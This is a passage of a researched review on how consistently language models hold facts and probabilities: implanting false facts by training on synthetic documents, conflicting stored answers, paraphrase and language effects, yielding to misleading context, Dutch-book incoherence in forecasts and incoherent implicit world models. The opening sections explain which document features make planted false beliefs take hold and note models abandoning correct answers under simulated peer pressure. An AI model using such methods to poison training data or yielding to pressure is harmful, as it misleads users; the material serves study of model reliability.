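In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested pages like these on a much larger model. They took Llama 3.3 70B, a fully trained open model from Meta, and tried to overwrite what it had learnt. For each of 24 false facts, another AI model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

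A model that merely repeats a sentence hasn't absorbed much, so they measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learnt in ordinary training. They tested it in three ways:

1. They gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write software for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
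2. They challenged the model. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns.
3. They examined its activations with probes trained to separate true statements from false ones.

How well a fact took hold depended largely on how plausible it was to begin with:

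| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, and even a specially trained probe could not tell it from a true fact |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold, and the special probe missed three of five such facts |
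| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges, but the special probe detected it |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged |

The result for events after the cutoff is less impressive than it looks, because there was no earlier knowledge to overwrite and many of these claims were already plausible to the model. The special probe also came from a separate experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

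More reasoning didn't remove the false facts. Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake documents, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. The gravity model was less consistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. So the training had added a false answer without removing the true one, and the task determined which one the model gave.

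It is unclear whether such a model "believes" the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that researchers can't assume it does, since the model might be playing a role or answering differently in different contexts. According to the paper, the same problem arises for facts learnt in the ordinary way. Slocum and colleagues did compare their models with one instructed to pretend the fact was true. The instructed model gave the false answer to direct questions but mostly dropped it when told to scrutinize its own reasoning, which suggests that the document-trained models weren't just pretending.

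Putting a false fact in the system prompt also worked only until someone challenged it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training a model on documents about many different facts, each headed by the fact it assumed, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as established. The model came close to models trained on a single fact on some tests, but not on others.

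### Agreement between documents, and their sources

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents helped implant the false facts in a model. They began with documents that sometimes contradicted the invented world, referred to the false fact only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise one feature at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the fact more directly each helped substantially. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

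In a separate test, they changed the people and institutions named in the finished documents. Some versions cited well-known authorities, others invented ones, and others nobody. This made no difference to how well the models learned the fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests, but those tests used technical language, and the rewriting had also made the documents more generic.

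This fits how pretraining works, since a model can learn to predict a claim without recording who made it. But the researchers changed the sources in all the documents at once. They never trained a model on credible documents that said one thing and dubious documents that said another, so source credibility might matter more when it is the only way to choose between conflicting claims. An earlier study they cite, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), suggests that models can learn during training to give more weight to reliable-looking documents.

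With the total held at 40,000 documents, making them more varied had little effect on how the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it made the model much more likely to apply the fact in related tasks. The model began to learn most facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. This is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but the researchers added the documents together at the end, and they might have had less effect if scattered through pretraining.

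### Where rival facts collide

If a model can store two incompatible answers, something inside it must determine which one it gives. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for that mechanism in four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in only one fact, such as the university the person attended. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same people without the contradictory biographies.

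The researchers then asked the models for the disputed facts and used a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy trained without contradictions became almost completely certain, while the other copy's became less certain as probability shifted to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

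The researchers tested whether the components they had identified affected the answer by strengthening the attention heads that favoured the university or company the model had not given as its answer. This switched the model to the other answer in 84% to 99% of cases. The success rate was only 48% to 78% for conflicts about real people and events. Real names appear throughout the original training data, so fewer heads favoured only one of the two answers.

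They found no sign of a general mechanism for settling contradictions. Intervening only on the heads that recurred in at least half the conflicts changed the answer in at most 52% of the cases with invented people and 29% of the real ones. They suggest instead that separate circuits retrieve the conflicting facts and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal. This would explain why the gravity model gave different answers in different tasks.

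The evidence for where the conflict appears is stronger than the evidence for where the model stores the facts. The researchers intervened only on attention heads, although earlier research had linked the other main components of each layer to factual recall. They also added the contradictions after pretraining, and contradictions that a model learns during pretraining may affect it differently.

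### The same question in different words

If the prompt helps determine which stored answer a model gives, rewording a question should sometimes change the answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested this on 13 models. They produced several paraphrases of each question and used two automated checks to discard any that changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning. The researchers also turned off the random element in the models' choice of words, so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the question.

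On SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and an average of 37.4% across the paraphrases. But its grade changed with the wording for 29.7% of the questions, and for 13.9%, the grade in the original wording differed from the most common grade. The overall score barely moved because the questions it got wrong after a change in wording were roughly balanced by others it got right.

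The study shows that a model's grade often depends on the wording of the question, but the rate of outright contradiction could be higher or lower than these figures. The possible grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that named a person in response to one wording and declined to answer another counted as inconsistent, although it had not contradicted itself. Two different wrong names counted as consistent because both were graded incorrect.

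Across all models and tests, as many as 47% of questions got mixed grades. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, though neither group was fully so. These results roughly agree with *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which found that models gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the wording varied.

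If a model correctly answers any one paraphrase of a question, Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that it has the knowledge but can't retrieve it reliably. That is often plausible, but more paraphrases also give a model more chances to guess right. In their tests, six of seven models got more questions right when they wrote their own paraphrases before answering. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its wrong ones rose from 40% to 68%. Its score would have been much lower under a rule that deducts a point for each error, like AA-Omniscience's.

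Changing the language of a question can have a similar effect. A model learns from different documents in each language, and some facts are covered much better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that the factual answers of four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, varied systematically between languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that on difficult questions, two models almost never gave the right answer in every language. Some of the variation was random, since answers in languages with less training text also differed more when the researchers repeated a question.

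Models differ widely in how consistent they are across languages. In *SWORD* (2026), a test in which models judged true and altered factual statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about equally reliable in all the languages, while several smaller open models were noticeably more reliable in some than in others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages for 97.9% of Swiss popular votes, which are matters of opinion, while a Mistral model did so for only 50%. This consistency may come partly from post-training on political questions, so GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily as consistent about facts.

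### Steady answers that give way

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question may still change that answer when it is given misleading material. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the context, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had always named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to another Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis, when several simulated colleagues agreed on Palis.

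True statements could also mislead the models. In some tests, the researchers kept the question the same but surrounded it with true facts about a plausible wrong answer. For a question about Newton, they might add facts about Leibniz. Such facts don't contradict the right answer, but they can make a model more likely to give the wrong name.

Xu and colleagues suspected that a model would be more likely to keep a correct answer under pressure if it could also answer related questions. For each question, they wrote about eight related ones, such as questions about Viana's career, and measured how often the model answered them correctly. They then compared the 35% of questions with the highest scores on related questions to the 35% with the lowest. When one or a few simulated colleagues applied pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 82% in the high-scoring group and 71% in the low-scoring group.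 The accuracy of a version that reasons before answering fell to 88% and 77%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap did not shrink as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

A model is sometimes right to give way, because the context might contain a correction. Xu et al. used only facts that don't change over time, so the model had no good reason to abandon the right answer, but it could not detect that the colleagues in the experiment were simulated. They also trained a model to keep newly learnt answers whatever the context contained, and its average accuracy under pressure was 61%, compared with 31% to 33% for more conventional training. They acknowledge that this method could also make a model keep wrong answers.

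### When the supplied documents disagree

Search tools add new contradictions to a model's context. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. When documents conflict, their sources are often the best guide to which one to trust.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models use that guide. It gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, attributed each table to a made-up source, and asked the models to choose between the two values. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The sources clearly affected the models' choices, unlike in the training experiments by Slocum and colleagues. One likely reason is that the source's name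 is in the context when the model answers, whereas during training the model may never link the name to the claim.

Repetition alone overturned this ranking. When the researchers included the same table from the same social media user twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table, although the second copy added no evidence. When they named two different users above a single table, most of the government's advantage remained. The models apparently responded to repeated text, not to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling the models to consider the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

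The invented tables left out much that a real reader would use, such as writing style and the plausibility of the claim, and the models had to choose without reasoning first. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which used named sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, also found that no model consistently favoured the more reliable source. GPT-4o often favoured whichever source came last.

Schuster and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could choose "can't be answered". With no sources named, nothing in the tables favoured either value, so this was the right choice. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

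## Forecasts from one model that cannot all be right

Testers can check forecasts for coherence before anyone knows what will happen. In September 2026 two economists used an old theorem about betting to measure how inconsistent a model's forecasts are across separate conversations.

### Bets that win whatever happens

The theorem treats a probability as a price. If a model gives an event a 40% chance, 40 cents should be its fair price for either buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of trades at such prices that guarantees the other side a profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case in which exactly one of two events must happen, and the model gives the first a 60% chance and the second a 50% chance. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whichever event happens.

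The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, at the odds those probabilities imply, that wins in every outcome. If a model's probabilities are coherent, every bet has an average profit of zero by the model's own figures, so any combination of bets also averages zero and can't win every time.

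Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give an example from their data in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the forecast comes true, buying the two separate tickets for 78.33 cents and selling the "either" ticket for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in one of the ranges, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on another. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor makes 3.34 cents in both cases, or about 1.1 cents per $1 ticket.

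These bets are hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that incoherence need not cost anyone money, since people can refuse to bet, and that the incoherent party would be sure to gain if a bettor took the opposite side of every trade. The profit is still useful as a measurement, because making the probabilities consistent requires moving at least one of them by that much, and none has to move further. In the example, it is enough to raise the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011.

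### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar chose two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall in each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked about each combination in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked. A program then found the most profitable set of bets against each set of answers.

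They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per dollar staked, which was still too large to be a rounding effect. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.199. At least one of its probabilities would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set consistent.

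Accuracy varied far less than coherence. It was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The range is narrow partly because skill can improve forecasts of daily returns only a little. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still average about 0.205 on these questions. Squaring also makes moderate errors look small, since a forecast ten percentage points from the true probability adds only 0.01 to the score on average. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

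Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond the stock market. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B stated missed that total by 0.12, and that those read from the model's first token missed it by 0.29.

### Linked questions and a phone battery

Forecasts were more incoherent when the questions had more logical links. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once, such as the chance that stock A falls sharply while stock B rises slightly, the guaranteed profit went up. Some of that increase could come from having more questions, since a bettor with more bets to choose from can never do worse. They therefore compared two kinds of question sets of equal size, one in which the joint probabilities had to sum to a single-stock probability and one in which they did not. The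 linked sets were more incoherent even at equal size.

The wording of the request mattered too. They tested this only on GPT-OSS-120B:

- Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. Telling it to count them itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent.
- Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.
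- Most of the irrelevant remarks they tried raised it as well, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The worst, such as a user's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised it about tenfold.

A stray number could do this by shifting every answer towards it. Suppose a model would give an event 30% and its opposite 70%, and a mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards that figure. The first answer becomes 34% and the second stays at 70%. They add up to 104%, so someone betting against the model is guaranteed a profit of 2 cents per dollar staked, ten times the model's normal average. The user's hunch might contain some information about the stock, but it can't be evidence for both an event and its opposite.

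The model's incoherence started so low that, even after rising tenfold, it was still below Mistral Small's without any distraction. The rise is a bigger problem for the ranking of models than for this model, because nobody has checked whether the order would stay the same if all 15 were given the text about the phone battery.

### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, because one possible world matches all of its forecasts. Extreme confidence can make coherence easy. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found almost no incoherence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model when all its questions had the same format. He then found that the model gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for nearly everything.

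Incoherence guarantees some error. Dragonevskiy extends a known result that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score in every outcome. In the stock example, the adjustment of 0.011 lowers the total squared error by about 0.0004 whatever the stock does. The gain is tiny, but it requires no more information about the stock.

### The law of total probability

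Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a rule that matters whenever a forecast depends on some other unknown. One of his questions is about whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette reports that it won't, but the Gazette may be careful or careless. On the evidence supplied, the chance that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability says that the overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

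0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
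| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The top two models were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven did well on the simplest problems that stated every number, which only require arithmetic. The gaps were largest when a claim had several parts and the evidence was given in words, such as a note that a source was "almost always correct". Haiku's average gap on these problems was 0.80.

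Some of these gaps arose only because the models' answers were unstable. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to separate the gaps that changed with the wording from those that persisted. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap in the table, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist. These estimates are fairly uncertain because they come from only 83 comparisons per model.

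Longer reasoning did not make the forecasts more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. It is fairer to compare one model's answers to different wordings of the same question, and there too the answers with more reasoning were no more coherent. But all seven models reasoned to some extent, and some reasoning may be necessary for coherence even if more of it adds nothing. Filbry and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in three open models and found that reasoning greatly improved how well the models updated probabilities on new evidence.

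In every model, direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. For each model, the calculation from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half the cases.

### Do models act on the odds they state?

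A model's probabilities would matter less if they had no bearing on its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined whether one underlying degree of belief could account for both. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model about each case 16 separate times, sometimes for a probability and sometimes for a decision. They then estimated a single number for the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

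For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting the rest as all the other answers together.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision to models in three ways. They told a model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins two points or loses one. The bet gains points on average when the probability is above one third, so all three descriptions call for the same choice. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

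Earlier work is more mixed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' medical decisions reflected information about the diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but barely took it into account, even when errors carried severe penalties. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in simple grid worlds sometimes failed even though they apparently had the information they needed.

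These results are compatible. A model's choices can be predictable because it is more willing to act the more likely it thinks an event is, even if it acts at the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder saw roughly this in weaker models. Their study doesn't contradict Andrews and Sarkar either, because each case concerned a single yes-or-no event. A model could pass with probabilities that would contradict each other if it were asked about several linked events.

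### How people compare

Human probability judgments are also incoherent. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former student activist, and most participants rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five recent models never made this kind of mistake in English, and the other two made it in 5% and 10% of cases. The Linda problem appears in many textbooks, which may have helped the models avoid the mistake. All five failed about 30% of the time on a less famous test, which checks whether a probability moves in the right direction as some quantity increases.

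Human experts also make forecasts that cannot all be right. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) had professional traders price bets on the future values of stocks. The prices violated the standard theory of rational choice. The researchers attributed this to subadditivity, the tendency to judge the parts of an event to be more likely in total than the whole. The model in Andrews and Sarkar's example made the opposite error, as its forecasts for the two parts added up to less than its forecast for the whole.

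Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that older models deviated from the rules of probability in systematic ways, much as people do. But none of the eight reasoning models tested in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the wide variation in people's answers. The study asked 25 to 30 people to judge each of 210 everyday inferences.

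Nobody seems to have given people the 14 stock questions, so there is no direct comparison. A fair one would be hard to make, because a person who answers the questions in one sitting remembers their earlier answers, while a model in a new session has no access to its own.

### Should separate sessions agree at all?

If fourteen strangers each answered one of the questions, their answers would almost certainly be inconsistent, but that wouldn't make any of them irrational. Filbry and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they asked three models linked questions about future events in separate conversations. The answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and type of rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply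 the rules of probability but don't have a lasting set of beliefs shared across separate conversations.

Some disagreement between sessions is harmless. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, remark that an election model which gives 48% on one run and 50% on another is not thereby worthless, and they designed a measure that tolerates small differences. Reasoning adds to the variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to take. (Whether one should then credit the belief to the model or to the single conversation is a separate question.)

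Chance doesn't explain the stock forecasts, though. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. Unlike the strangers, the sessions also shared the same weights and 60 returns. Only the question differed, and asking about one range adds no information about the stock.

Training can make a model's answer depend on the form of the question. Dragonevskiy imagines a training corpus by two authors who contradict each other and write in different styles. If the author who affirms a claim wrote 80% of the text in one style and 20% of the text in the other, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. These figures correctly predict what the author would write, but they are a poor guide to whether the claim is true, because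 a user's choice of style is not evidence about it. In his tests of small models, switching between a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false one made guaranteed profits possible, averaging 0.02 to 0.15 per dollar.

The easiest remedy for a user with several linked questions is to ask them together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 into one request, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. But consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that automatically reconciled its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimized it for, but not on others, and its forecasts did not improve.

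Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models on groups of linked questions, with the Dutch-book profit as part of the reward. Dragonevskiy tried such a penalty on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. In his first experiment, half the runs became coherent in useless ways, such as answering 50% to everything. Adding a reward for matching known facts largely fixed this, and clashes between a claim and its negation almost disappeared with no loss of factual accuracy. The same method also removed those clashes in the 7-billion-parameter version, but in one of four runs the model's accuracy on factual questions fell to about the level of guessing.

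## Correct taxi routes from an impossible street map

A route through a city implies that certain streets exist, and thousands of routes together imply a whole map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test whether models that give good directions have a coherent map of the city, much as linked forecasts can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent.

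Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and worked out routes between them on a map of 4,580 junctions. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". They then trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch to predict the next move, using only these lines and not the map. One model learnt from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

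On journeys that were not in the training text, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were legal from start to finish. The model trained on the shortest routes also found the shortest one 97% of the time.

### Two tests on a toy map

Researchers often test for a world model, an internal picture of how some part of the world works, by checking whether each predicted move is legal. But a model can pass this test without such a picture. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

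The researchers therefore compared which sequences of several moves a model would accept. For example, a map might have six junctions, with A, B and C in a row from west to east and D, E and F directly south of them. All the streets are one-way and run east or south.

From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to E, where the only way on is east to F. A model with the right map should accept the same continuations after both routes. If it accepts a continuation after one route but not the other, it is treating one junction as two. (A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1%.)

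A model that accepted every move everywhere would pass that test, so the researchers also checked whether models could tell different places apart. Cars at A and B can both go east or south, so the next move does not distinguish the two places. But "east, east", "east, south, east" and "south, east, east" are all possible from A and run off the map from B. Recall is the share of these three differences that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real. A model that separates A from B only by "east, east" has a recall of one third and a precision of 100%.

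| Training routes | Next move legal | Same place treated alike | Recall for different places | Precision for different places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The low recall in the first two rows is partly an effect of the training data, which contained no pointless turns. Those models would therefore be expected to reject many legal but wasteful moves. That doesn't explain why they so often treated one junction as two. The model trained on random routes told different places apart almost perfectly, but it still made this mistake half the time.

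### Flyovers and detours

To see what map the random-route model implied, Vafa and colleagues generated thousands of its routes and had a program draw the streets they required. The program kept the junctions in their true positions and used real streets wherever it could, but it still had to draw streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that passed over the streets in between. The researchers then mislabelled moves in correct routes at random, at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the model's map.

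They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate roughly a third of journeys would have included a forced move. About a third failed, so one forced move was apparently enough to make the route invalid most of the time. The random-route model did far better, with 97% of its routes still valid when half the moves were forced and 74% when three quarters were.

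### Is there a real map inside?

A driver with a perfect map will also give impossible directions if they are wrong about where they are. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that the taxi model made this kind of error. They describe a study with their colleague Freitas that recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from the model's activations. The model located itself correctly on this map during ordinary journeys. On long journeys or after many detours, its signal for the current junction became so weak that noise could activate the wrong junction and produce an illegal move.

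The impossible map doesn't rule out that the model has the knowledge but can't always apply it. A model that has lost its place may give several moves in a row that would be correct somewhere else, which would distort a reconstructed map more than random mislabelling would. The result is the same for a passenger, but an engineer would want to know which part to repair.

The best-known evidence for internal world models comes from Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Li and colleagues (2023) trained models only on lists of moves and found that probes could read the state of the board from the models' activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, so the models were using this information.

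Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of these Othello models. The model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while the one trained on artificial games did well on both and kept playing almost perfectly under forced moves. As with the taxis, more varied training produced a more coherent model. Expert players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, so a model that learns from them is rarely penalized for errors about the rest.

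A model may also keep only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello models further training to reproduce the whole board. Their boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Learning to predict moves still helped with judging which colour had more pieces. After further training on that task, a model that could already predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

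### Orbits without gravity

The main experiment in the 2025 study was about planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits accurately without being able to explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the orbits from a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on a planet. It predicted the forces in our solar system poorly, even with 1% of the true forces as examples.

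For a larger set of systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found five different formulas for five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program did find Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

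The researchers conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because the five samples were random selections of predictions from the same test set. If the predictions fit no simple law, the search program may return a different, poorly fitting formula each time. The predictions were still clearly far from Newton's law.

The test was also hard, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the model received only positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training. The model also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass.

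*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the cause, points out that the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, so a lack of data is probably not the reason. A likelier reason is that predicting positions doesn't require forces, and Kepler did it without them. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

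### From small models to chatbots

The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than the largest chatbots. The models also learnt only from moves or coordinates, whereas a chatbot's training text includes descriptions of Manhattan and many explanations of gravity. These models' failures are therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot has learnt about either subject. But like these models, a chatbot that does well on ordinary questions may still fail when the situation changes slightly.

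Both studies included a small test of general-purpose models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted the same further clues after each set, and it did so only 21% of the time. The best model, from the Qwen 1.5 family, did so 53% of the time.

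In 2025, researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the other 440 forces without telling the model that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its sun, so ten examples are more than enough for anyone who thinks of gravity. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since replaced all three models.

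### Defining a concept and failing to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues studied this gap between stating a rule and using it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

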